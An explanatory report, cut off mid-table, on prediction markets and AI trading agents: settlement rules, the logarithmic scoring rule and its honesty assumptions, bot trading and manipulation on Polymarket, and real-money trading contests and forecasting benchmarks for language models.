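# AI agents as traders in prediction markets, and what trading does to their honesty

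## What is a prediction market, and why should money at stake make a trader honest?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on a candidate's victory trades at 60 cents, people commonly read that as a 60% chance of winning. Organised betting on American elections goes back to the curb exchanges of New York in the 1880s, and small academic markets, such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, later revived it. The trade became large in 2024. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, put the volume on that year's US presidential winner at roughly $3.6 billion on Polymarket, an offshore blockchain exchange. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange that had opened its election contracts a month before the vote, handled more than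 $250 million.

AI models now trade too. The forecasting company FutureSearch put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, according to an analysis by the company's head in Asterisk (2026). *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) notes that Robinhood, a large American retail broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Economists have long argued that a trader with money at stake has a reason to reveal what it believes, because a bet against its own belief loses money on average. But a trader can also profit by hiding information, pushing a price, or tampering with the event or with the record that settles the bet. Which incentive is stronger depends a good deal on how the market works.

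### Contracts, prices and settlement

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. Each contract is worth 60 cents to the trader, so buying one yields an expected profit of 10 cents. Buying also pushes the price up, and once it reaches 60 cents, buying another contract yields no expected profit. A trader who thinks the price is too high can sell or, equivalently, buy the "No" contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so their prices should add up to about $1.

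The price is a useful approximation of a probability, but it has some known flaws. Crane and Strumpf note that inferring beliefs from the price depends on how beliefs and stakes are spread among the traders. A 60-cent price could come from many small buyers who believe 65%, or from one rich buyer who believes 90%. Page and Clemen (2013) showed that when an exchange pays no interest on the money a contract ties up, traders whose beliefs are close to the price stay out. More of them stay out on the side of the favourite, where a contract costs more, so the prices of events far in the future can drift away from the probabilities.

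After the event, somebody has to decide what happened, and so who gets the dollar. This decision is called the settlement. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome for an ordinary market by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. If two proposals in a row are disputed, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. Markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall skip this procedure and settle by formula from an averaged price feed. On Manifold, a play-money site where users write the questions, the person who created a question also settles it, and moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional cases. In every case the contract pays according to the settlement, which can differ from what actually happened. Polymarket warns users that a market resolves according to its written rules, not its title.

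A price also deserves more trust when more money is at stake. In a thin market, where there are so few traders or so little money that a small trade moves the price, a badly wrong price can persist because nobody finds it worth correcting. Asterisk's analysis describes Kalshi's weekly questions about COVID-19 in 2021, which drew about $8,000 each on average. One, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending December 28, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and settled as Yes.

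Crane and Strumpf's data on the 2024 elections contain a similar case. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, on which 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Kalshi beat every poll-based model in the national race. But in 24 House district contracts, which together drew less than $250,000, Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than the constant 50%, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight's model scored 0.192. More money does not reliably improve accuracy, though. In Asterisk's sample of Kalshi and Polymarket questions, higher volume went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more.

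### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. In an example from Kalshi's help page *The Orderbook*, the best offer to buy Yes is 71 cents and the best offer to sell it is 74. A newcomer can buy at 74 or sell at 71 immediately, or post its own offer and wait. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the two best offers as the market's probability, so offers at 34 and 40 cents appear as 37%, though there may be nobody willing to trade at 37 cents. The exchange creates new contracts when offers from the two sides add up to a dollar. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange takes their dollar and issues one Yes contract and one No contract.

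An automated market maker is a formula that replaces the waiting counterparty. It always quotes a price and trades with anyone, and it raises the price of Yes a little with every Yes contract it sells. Somebody has to fund it because it tends to lose money to traders who know more than the current price reflects. Manifold combines both mechanisms. A bet first meets any standing orders from other users and then goes to the market maker, whose pool of play money comes from the fee for creating the question and any later subsidy. The larger the pool, the more a trader must stake to shift the price.

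### What honesty can mean for a trader

The claim that having money at stake makes a trader honest can mean at least three things, and it can be true of a trader in one sense but not in another.

A trader is honest if it buys or sells until the price equals the probability it believes. If it thinks an event is 70% likely, it withholds some of its information by stopping when the price reaches 60%, and it makes the price misleading by buying until it reaches 80%.

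A trader speaks honestly when what it tells others, in a public comment or a report to its owner, matches what it believes. A trader can buy until the price reaches 0.70 and then post a comment that puts the chance at 40%. Economists call such comments "cheap talk" because the market neither pays nor charges for them. In some of the markets in Galanis's experiments with AI traders, the agents could post public comments alongside their trades, but their earnings depended only on the trades.

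On the remaining reading, an honest trader does not interfere with the event or its official record. Someone who bets on a high temperature and then warms the thermometer is dishonest in this sense, even though the bet may have matched what they believed the thermometer would show. The forecaster and entrepreneur Emile Servan-Schreiber lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around these markets (Servan-Schreiber, 2026, in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*).

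Accuracy is different from honesty in all three senses. An honest trader with a poor model of the world will move the price to the wrong level. The usual test of accuracy is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and a trader can fail it without ever misrepresenting a belief. A trader who bribes the referee, on the other hand, may forecast the result extremely well. An accurate record is therefore weak evidence of honesty in any of the three senses.

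### Paying for true beliefs: the logarithmic market scoring rule

The theoretical argument that stakes encourage honest trading builds on a way of paying individual forecasters. A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its true belief. Some natural payment rules instead reward exaggeration. For example, a sponsor might pay $1 times the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes 70% then expects 58 cents from an honest report and 70 cents from a report of 100%, so it exaggerates.

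Squaring the error removes the temptation to misreport a probability. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) describes an American football contest that awarded 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability given to the losing team. A contestant who believes a team has a 70% chance of winning can expect 16 points for honestly reporting 70%, 12 for reporting 60%, and zero for reporting 90%.

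Such a rule deals with one forecaster at a time. Hanson (2007) turned it into a market in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The market has a single current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. These payments cancel from one trader to the next, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people trade.

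The logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, is the version in which the score is b times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The sponsor chooses the number b, which sets the depth of the market. A trader who moves the price from p0 to p therefore receives

b ln(p/p0) if the event happens, and

b ln((1−p)/(1−p0)) if it does not.

One of these amounts is a gain and the other a loss. Write q for the trader's own belief. The expected profit is then

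b [ q ln(p/p0) + (1−q) ln((1−p)/(1−p0)) ].

The derivative of expected profit with respect to the stopping price p is b [ q/p − (1−q)/(1−p) ], which simplifies to b(q−p) / (p(1−p)). This is positive when p is below the trader's belief q, zero when the two are equal, and negative when p is above q, so expected profit is highest at p = q. The derivative does not depend on the starting price p0, so the trader should stop at its own belief whatever price the previous trader left.

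Take b = 100, a starting price of 0.50 and a trader who believes 0.70.

| Trader moves the price to | Result if the event happens | Result if it does not | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | $6.07 |
| 0.70 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | $8.23 |
| 0.80 | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | $5.41 |
| 0.90 | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

In the same trade, the trader pays $51.08 for about 84.7 Yes contracts, which moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70. The first contract costs about 50 cents and the last about 70, for an average of 60 cents. Since the trader believes each contract is worth 70 cents, they expect to profit on every contract until the price reaches that level and to lose on any bought after it. A thin market under this formula is one with a small b, where less money is needed to move the price. With b = 10, the same move would cost only $5.11. If the market starts at 0.50 with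 b = 100, the sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.31.

The result also holds without the logarithm. In 2022, Manifold adopted a constant-function market maker for its yes/no questions (described in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*). Market makers of this kind keep a fixed function of the shares in their pool constant through every trade. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) connects them to markets built on proper scoring rules. The payoffs differ from the LMSR's, but a trader still does best to stop trading when the price matches its belief.

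### The conditions behind the result

*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states that under the LMSR, truthful trading is the best strategy for a "myopic risk-neutral trader". The result depends on the trader being both myopic and risk-neutral, and on three further background assumptions.

A risk-neutral trader cares only about average profit, not the spread of possible results. Most people do care about the spread, at least when the sums are large for them. Suppose the trader in the example has only $100 and values each doubling of its wealth equally. It would stop trading at about 0.60, because the $51 loss at 0.70 weighs more heavily than the $34 gain. A cautious trader's price thus understates how far its belief differs from the market's. A separate difficulty is whether an AI model has any attitude to a loss, or anything that works as a stake.

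A myopic trader considers only the current trade. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) points out that scoring rules in general no longer guarantee honesty in a trader's earlier trades once it can trade again. Suppose a trader who believes the probability is 0.70 first pushes the price down from 0.50 to 0.30, at an expected loss of $25.66. A second trader takes this for bad news and pushes the price down to 0.20. The first trader then buys until the price reaches 0.70, for an expected profit of $58.27. At the second trader's expense, the bluff earns an expected total of about $32.60, compared with $8.23 for honest trading.

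This trick works only if a second trader follows without suspecting it. Galanis, drawing on earlier work by Michael Ostrovsky, explains that for a broad class of contracts, the price ends up reflecting all the information sophisticated traders have, even when they plan ahead. The final price can therefore be right even after a good deal of dishonest trading.

The trader must also have no outside stake, meaning no gain or loss outside the market that depends on the price or the event. Pushing the price to 0.80 in the worked example sacrifices only $2.82 of expected profit, so a trader who gains $3 elsewhere from the higher price does better by misleading. A stake in the event itself can also change what a trader is willing to pay. A farmer who will lose the harvest in a drought may pay 30 cents for a drought contract while believing the chance of drought is 20%, because the dollar would arrive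 when the farmer most needs it. Hanson's statement of the theory excludes such cases by requiring what he calls event-independent utility, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to the trader whatever happens.

After moving the price to 0.70, the trader in the example is $84.73 better off if the event happens than if it does not. The scoring rule assumes that the trader can only estimate the event's probability, not change it. If the trader can change it for less than $84.73, the same rule that rewards an honest forecast also rewards interference, and the reward grows with the size of the position.

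Finally, the market has to pay out according to what actually happened. A trader that expects settlement errors will trade on the probable ruling instead of the probable event. If it thinks the event is 70% likely but expects the settlement to be wrong one time in ten, in either direction, its best price is 0.66. The trader is being honest about the ruling, but the price is slightly wrong as a forecast of the event. If the trader can influence the ruling, the error can be much larger.

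### Why the guarantee is weaker in an order book

The LMSR proof needs a counterparty that will always trade, at prices the trader knows beforehand. An order book provides this only for the offers already in it. In Kalshi's example, buyers are at 71 cents and sellers at 74, so a trader who believes 73% loses a cent on average by buying and two by selling. It can post an offer to buy at 72, but the offer may never find a taker, and other traders learn only that somebody would pay 72, not that the trader believes 73%. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, a study of Polymarket's order book, makes the point that the higher these trading costs are, the less information reaches the price.

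Suppose a trader has a stronger opinion and believes the probability is 90%. In Kalshi's example, 5,010 contracts are on sale at 74 cents, and the trader will want them. Whether it can buy more at a good price depends on the other sellers. A large visible purchase may prompt them to raise their prices or withdraw, so the trader has reason to split its order, wait, and hide its interest. A trader that plans several trades against the LMSR may also conceal its belief, but the sponsor's formula fills a single trade of any size on a fixed price schedule. In an order book, concealment can be profitable even within what is really one purchase.

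It is also less clear why anyone takes the other side of a trade in an order book, where one trader's gain is another's loss, before fees. Crane and Strumpf cite Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem, which implies that rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not trade at all, roughly because someone who is eager to bet may know something the other trader doesn't. People do trade in real order books because some bet for fun or out of conviction, and better-informed traders profit from them. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) treated thin trading and irrational participation as defects of ordinary markets and offered the sponsor's subsidy as the remedy for both.

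The two largest exchanges use order books. In an order book, a trader still makes money on average by buying when the price is below its belief and selling when the price is above it, and still loses money by betting against its belief. But it is no longer always true that the trader does best by moving the price all the way to its belief and stopping there.

### Real money against play money among people

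If stakes produce honest prices, real-money markets ought to forecast better than play-money ones. Research on people tests this only indirectly, because it usually compares prices with outcomes and doesn't measure what traders believed. In the best-known test, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues followed 208 American football games in the 2003 season on two sites. Traders staked dollars on TradeSports and play money on NewsFutures, where the richest players could use their play money to bid for modest prizes. The average error was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers suggested that two effects might offset each other. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but in a play-money game traders can only become rich enough to move prices by forecasting well.

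Football is a favorable test for play money because the relevant information is public and plentiful. In other areas, the results tend to favor real money. Deimer and Poblete (2010), in *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets*, examined 44,169 trading observations on iPredict, which ran both kinds of contract, so their comparison avoids many of the differences between platforms. They found no significant difference in accuracy across all contracts, but the real-money contracts were significantly more accurate when both kinds covered the same event. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the earlier literature, with the two equally accurate in sports and real money more accurate on other events.

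Servan-Schreiber disputes this. He reports that Hypermind, the play-money market he runs, beat the real-money exchanges Betfair and PredictIt on four political upsets of 2016 and 2017, and Hypermind (2026) claims rough parity with Polymarket and Kalshi. He has a commercial interest in the answer, and four events are a small sample. The 2024 presidential election is weak evidence in the other direction. Prices on real-money markets implied about a 60% chance of a Trump victory, while forecasters with no money at stake put it at about 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Trump's victory favours the first forecast over the second by a factor of only 1.2.

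The size of the stake may matter more than whether there is one, but the studies conflict here too. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison of the national race, the markets without a cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185 (lower is better), while PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites Clinton and Huang's study of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle as consistent with the opposite view, that caps protect accuracy by keeping a few large positions from dominating the price. Clinton and Huang measured how often markets favored the correct outcome, which is a cruder measure because it gives no credit for justified confidence.

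Crane and Strumpf also looked at the traders, using data that Kalshi supplied. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took had no relation to the politics of the area where they lived. The data fit two explanations equally well. The frequent traders may have learned to set their preferences aside because they had money at stake, or people who bet on their hopes may lose and stop, leaving traders who were never inclined to bet that way.

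## How much of the trading is automated, and what do the programs do?

Some of the frequent traders who dominated Kalshi's 2024 election markets were probably programs. Crane and Strumpf report that in the 33 days before the vote, 79% of the volume came from accounts with more than 5,000 trades, or about 150 a day. Programs have since taken a growing share of trading on Polymarket, but estimates of that share range from about a quarter to three quarters, depending on what the analyst counts.

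### The size of the market, and where it is thin

Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026 (Radde, *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). The investment firm a16z crypto put October 2026 volume across all prediction markets at a record $123.6 billion (Basis Desk, *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume*, 2026). Most of the trading is on Kalshi, which had 80.5% of one week's total in late September (ReadWrite, *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B*, 2026).

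These totals greatly overstate the money at risk. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever it cost. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 5 cents pays $50 and adds $1,000 to the volume. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that counting both the buyer's and the seller's records of the same trade can double the figure. Open interest, the value of contracts that have not yet settled, is a better guide to the money at stake at any one time. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* reports that in July 2026, monthly volume passed $50 billion while open interest fell from around $2 billion to $1.2 billion.

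By Pew's count, sports made up 80% of Kalshi's volume and 39% of Polymarket's between July 2024 and April 2026. Politics made up 4% on Kalshi and 32% on Polymarket, and cryptocurrency made up 7% and 20%. Kalshi's market on the 2026 World Cup final drew about $1.9 billion. All trading on that year's American midterm elections came to $2.7 billion, less than traders have already put on the 2028 presidential race (Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026)).

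Many markets are still thinly traded despite the growth. The top 1% of the 764,000 Polymarket events covered in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) account for 64% of the volume, so more than 750,000 events share the rest. Trading can also be thin across a whole subject. Culture and entertainment drew $7.66 million in a summer week when total volume was just under $10 billion, according to DeFi Rate's *Weekly Prediction Markets Volume Falls Below $10B For First Time Since June*. But volume in a thinly traded subject can grow quickly. Contracts on governors' races drew $4.4 million in the 2024 cycle and $638 million in 2026.

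### Counting the bots

Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see when each wallet traded and at what price. The blockchain doesn't record whether a person or a program chose the trade, or whether the program used a language model. Analysts therefore have to infer automation from a wallet's behaviour, and each uses a different rule.

*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, uses the strictest rule for identifying bots and covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Bloomberg's Silverman, Popper and Patino, uses a looser rule devised by the economist Joshua Della Vedova. *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), an essay from the investment firm IOSG, quotes Bloomberg's profit figures and says bots make up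 5% of wallets and 75% of volume. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) covers only traders who accepted standing offers on contracts about whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall.

| Count | Period | A wallet is a bot if it | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | Sept 2025 to Aug 2026 | placed orders in all 24 hours of some day, typically under a minute apart | 0.5% of wallets, 63% of trades, 28% of money |
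| Silverman and colleagues | Since the start of 2025 | averaged 50 trades per active day, or made 1,000 in all | 5% of wallets, 75% of volume |
| Armani | Feb to Mar 2026 | made at least 1,000 trades over at least 10 days | 55% of volume in 5-minute contracts, 62% in 15-minute, 45% in hourly, 31% in longer ones |

Bitquery's rule misses any program that stops trading at night. Bloomberg's would count a person as a program if they had made a little over two trades a day since January 2025. Even on the same ledger, the estimate varies widely with the rule. The wallets Bitquery classified as automated handled 24% of the money if a wallet counts only in the months when it passed the test, 28% if passing once is enough, and 44% if the test uses the times when trades went through instead of when the wallet acted. The growth in automated trading is clearer than its exact share. In August 2026, 49%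 of the money matched on Polymarket had a program on at least one side of the trade, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

Claims that bots make up 30% or 42% of volume also circulate, often without saying what was counted. Both figures fall within the range that Bitquery gets by varying its test, so neither is absurd, but neither is much use without a definition. The claim that over 30% of Polymarket wallets use AI agents is harder to believe, because even Bloomberg's loose rule makes only 5% of wallets bots of any kind. *Is the Human Layer in Crypto Dying?*, from blocmates, repeats the claim without a source, along with an unsourced figure of 18% of volume. Blocmates also repeats a comparison of 880 bots with 9,702 humans, the subject of *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* by 0xinsider, which sells trading analytics. The average bot in the comparison made $119,156 and the average human $12,671.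 One trader's gain on an exchange is another's loss, so a sample in which both groups come out well ahead must leave out most of the losers.

Another popular figure is that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket wallets are bots. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reported this figure from a review of the public leaderboard. As Jeff points out, we can't judge how bots do in general from a list of the biggest winners.

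No comparable public record exists for Kalshi, the larger exchange, and none of the counts separates AI traders from simpler bots. In all of them, automation is heaviest where contracts settle soonest. In Bitquery's data, programs accounted for 55% of the money in the last 15 minutes before settlement and 16% when more than a week remained. Programs are scarcest on questions about politics or war that take a long time to settle, which are the questions people most often want forecast.

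### Arbitrage between prices that should sum to $1

Suppose Yes costs 46 cents and No costs 51. A program that buys one of each pays 97 cents and collects $1 whatever happens. If buyers are bidding 53 cents for Yes and 50 for No, the program can give the exchange $1 for a new pair and sell it for $1.03. This also works for questions with several outcomes. When exactly one of three candidates will win, the three Yes contracts should cost $1 together and the three No contracts $2, because two of the No contracts will pay $1 each. If the No contracts cost 58, 63 and 75 cents, a program can buy all three for $1.96 and make a guaranteed profit of 4 cents.

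Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched Polymarket's records from April 2024 to April 2025 for trades of this kind. They grouped the trades each account made within about an hour, counted the complete sets of contracts it had assembled, and compared their cost with the guaranteed payment. The total profit was $39.6 million, of which $17.3 million came from buying No across several outcomes, $11.1 million from buying Yes across several outcomes, and $10.6 million from Yes-and-No pairs. The ten most profitable accounts made about a fifth of the total, and the top account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions.

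The researchers also used a language model to look for logically linked questions, such as who would win the popular vote and whether that person would also win the presidency. Traders had earned only about $95,000 across 13 linked pairs of markets on the 2024 election, so nearly all the money came from adding up prices, which requires no understanding of the event.

The $40 million probably includes some luck. A trader might buy Yes at 40 cents and then buy No at 50 half an hour later, after the price of Yes has risen. This method treats that trader the same as one who bought both at once, though the first trader could have lost money.

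Arbitrage makes prices agree with each other. A Yes price of 46 cents and a No price of 51 imply two different probabilities for the same event, 46% and 49%, and buying both closes the gap. The program can profit without identifying which price was wrong, so its trades make the prices consistent without adding information about the event. Opportunities for this kind of trading are also shrinking. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a reconstruction of an election market in which such gaps lasted hours at first but under a minute as the market matured.

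### Market making

A market-making bot offers to buy at 48 cents and to sell at 52. If one person sells to it and another buys from it, it earns 4 cents without needing a view on the event. Unlike an automated market maker, which runs on a subsidised formula, the bot trades only at prices that should be profitable, and it can withdraw at any time. The risk is that it trades with someone better informed. If news raises the probability to 80% and someone buys at 52 before the bot cancels its offer, it loses 28 cents a contract, as much as it earns from seven ordinary pairs of trades.

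The bot protects itself by raising its prices after a burst of buying and lowering them after a burst of selling, so its prices come to reflect information that other traders brought. It also makes their trades cheaper. The bot adds little information of its own, but without it an informed trader might find nobody to trade with. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) attributes 84.1% of the volume from standing offers to the top 1% of the addresses that post them, so a busy market could quickly become thin if a few operators stopped trading.

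Posting offers seems to pay better than accepting them. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders tend to post offers while unsuccessful ones tend to accept them. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Accounts that count as bots under Bloomberg's rule made a combined $131 million from the start of 2025 to April 2026, although most of them lost money.

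Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the winning side more often than the bots did but still lost money, because they bought late and at bad prices. For example, someone who always buys at 90 cents can be right nine times in ten and earn nothing. This finding weakens the idea that a market rewards whoever knows most about the event. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises his result as almost no relation between skill at forecasting and skill at getting a good price.

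The bots' advantage may not be stable either. Over nine days in August 2026, the wallets that Bitquery classified as machine-run lost $473,000 before fees on contracts that opened and settled within the period. Everyone else gained $772,000 before fees, but both groups lost money after fees.

### Trading on the news first

Suppose a Polymarket contract pays $1 if bitcoin rises over the next 15 minutes. The price of bitcoin then jumps on a large crypto exchange, which raises the chance of a rise over the full period to 80%, but an offer to sell Yes at 50 cents is still open. The first bot to accept the offer expects to make 30 cents a contract. Bots can also profit from speed in sports markets, because fans watching a live stream see the match about 30 seconds late.

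According to Jeff, one wallet, 0x8dxd, used this method to turn $313 into $437,600 and won 98% of its bets. In January 2026 Polymarket introduced a fee of up to about 3% for anyone who accepts a standing offer in the 15-minute contracts. Jeff says the fee cut the wallet's overall win rate to 54.7%, though rivals chasing the same gap may have contributed. The wallet kept trading, and Bitquery found that by mid-August it had made 4.8 million trades and paid $1.8 million in fees.

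Trades like these add new information to the price, but that information is already public elsewhere and would have reached the price within seconds anyway. The profit comes largely from market makers who were slow to cancel their old quotes, and they have reason to respond by offering everyone worse prices. A price that adjusts two seconds sooner is of little use to someone who wants to know what will happen next month.

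### Trading on a language model's forecast

An AI trader can instead form its own estimate and compare it with the price. Suppose a language model reads the filings on a proposed merger and puts the chance of approval at 70%, while Yes costs 60 cents. If the model is right, each contract earns 10 cents on average. If the true chance is 55%, each contract loses 5 cents on average, and the purchase has pushed the price further from 55 cents.

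This is the only one of the four strategies that can add a new judgement about the event itself, and it does so only if the model has found or inferred something that other traders missed. A model that relies on the current price, or on the same few articles as everyone else, mostly repeats what is already in the price, and several copies of one model can make the same mistake. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language models real money to trade this way, and the models' results differed sharply between Kalshi and Polymarket.

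People no longer need to write their own trading programs. Chepkova quotes the co-founder of Valory, who calls the company's product Polystrat an autonomous agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. Sacra's *Agentic Trading Demands Unified API* describes products in which a user types an instruction, or picks a successful trader to follow, and the software places the orders. Armani counted 231 outside tools registered with Polymarket, including bots inside the messaging apps Telegram and Discord.

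These products make the bot counts harder to interpret, because a person who taps a button in Telegram all evening can leave the same trading record as a program. They also make it harder to judge how many independent opinions a price reflects, because when 100 people copy one trader, the market receives 101 orders based on a single forecast.

### Trades that carry no information

Wash trading, in which a trader trades with itself, adds nothing to the price. If someone with two wallets sells 1,000 contracts from one to the other, the volume rises by $1,000 but their total holdings don't change. Silverman and colleagues report that a likely motive is the hope of earning cryptocurrency rewards for being active.

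In November 2025, researchers at Columbia University estimated that wash trading had averaged 25% of all buying and selling on Polymarket over three years, though the share varied widely (Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by 'Artificial' Activity, Study Finds* (2025)). They were concerned that fictitious volume undermines the idea that a price reflects the views of a large crowd (Fortune 2025). Wash trades need not move the price, but they inflate trading volume, which people use to judge whether a market is thin. The 25% estimate may not hold for late 2026, because Polymarket charged no trading fees during the study period, when a wash trade cost almost nothing, and has since introduced them in many markets.

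A different abuse let traders back out of bets they had lost. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and notifies both sides immediately, but the trade becomes final only when it settles on the blockchain a little later. Before then, a trader could make the settlement fail, for example by moving the money they owed elsewhere. Shen and colleagues found 2.04 million failed settlements between August 2025 and August 2026 and attributed 994,196 of them to deliberate cancellation. Had those orders gone through, the people who placed them would have lost a net $103.7 million. One wallet, which traded only five-minute crypto contracts, let 287 positions settle and won 286 of them.

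The argument that stakes produce honesty fails for a trader who can cancel losing trades. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely should expect to lose 10 cents by paying 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. If they can cancel whenever they lose, they should expect to gain 20 cents, so their purchase reveals nothing about what they believe.

Some of the attackers targeted arbitrage bots. In a market on women's speed skating, one operator used ten wallets to post offers that would yield a sure profit if bought together. A bot began buying them, the operator cancelled, and the bot had to sell what it was left with to another wallet, which had placed a low bid in advance and later collected $4,415. The bot had calculated the profit correctly but treated a reported trade as a finished one. Polymarket closed one method of cancelling in April 2026 and tightened its control over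 users' funds in May, but Shen and colleagues still found failed settlements afterwards.

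## Do AI models forecast better when they trade for money?

The argument that stakes produce honest prices depends on traders losing their own money when they are wrong. When a language model loses $500 on a bet, its operator bears the loss, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to an AI trader.

An operator can give a model control of real money, but a gain or loss then appears to the model only as text, such as a lower account balance in its next prompt. The operator can also instruct the model to maximise profit, which works the same way whether the money is real or invented. Neither step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A stake changes the model itself only when a developer scores its forecasts or trades during training and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

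Trading contests therefore test how a finished model behaves when its prompt tells it to make money. They can't show whether a reward during training would make its forecasts more honest.

### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, researchers at Arcada Labs and Harvard gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and place trades. The researchers prompted it to maximise profit. Nobody overrode its decisions, but the software prevented it from putting more than 15% of its account into one market. From February 9, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket.

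| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Settled positions won | Polymarket return, Feb 9 to Mar 9 | Settled positions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.09% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.85% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.42% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.68% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.81% | 14.3% |
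| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.00% | no trades |

All six models lost money on Kalshi. The amount of research a model did, measured by web searches or by the amount of text it processed, had no clear relation to its results. Models did better if their first purchase in a market was on the side that eventually won, but that is close to saying that they did better when they guessed right. Six models are also too few to establish much about what correlates with success.

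The Kalshi results mostly reflect weather bets, such as those on the highest temperature in New York, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. The researchers chose the 29 series of markets that the models could trade there. On Polymarket, the models could search the whole exchange, and they lost only 1.1% on average.

*Prediction Arena* compares that 1.1% with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same dates, but its other figures make the 22.6% hard to believe. The Kalshi accounts had lost 13.8% on average by February 14 and 24.0% by March 9, which implies a loss of about 11% in between. If the 22.6% were right, the accounts would have lost only about 2% in their first four weeks and then about 12% in the six days to February 14. Yet Gemini 3 Pro's account had been falling since its second day, and Grok 4.1 Fast's had twice lost around 6% in a single session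 in early February. The true Kalshi figure for the matching dates is probably closer to 11%.

A large gap between the platforms still remains, but it may have little to do with forecasting. One model placed 18 trades on Polymarket and another placed none, and an account that mostly holds cash can't lose much.

*Prediction Arena*'s main weakness as evidence about honesty is that it has no comparison group of models forecasting the same events without money. It also leaves measuring calibration to future work. The losses show that these models traded badly, but not whether the money made their forecasts better or worse.

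### Newer models against markets and experts

All six of those models have successors, and *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested several of these newer models on 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions. The researchers began tracking the questions on September 14, 2026, and saved search results from commercial services every two days while the questions were open. They later gave the saved results to each model with the market price hidden. Saving the results in advance keeps them from revealing the outcome, a common error in such tests. When the researchers repeated the searches after the events, asking only for pages published beforehand, one service's results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions they checked.

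| Forecaster | Brier score on the last forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 |

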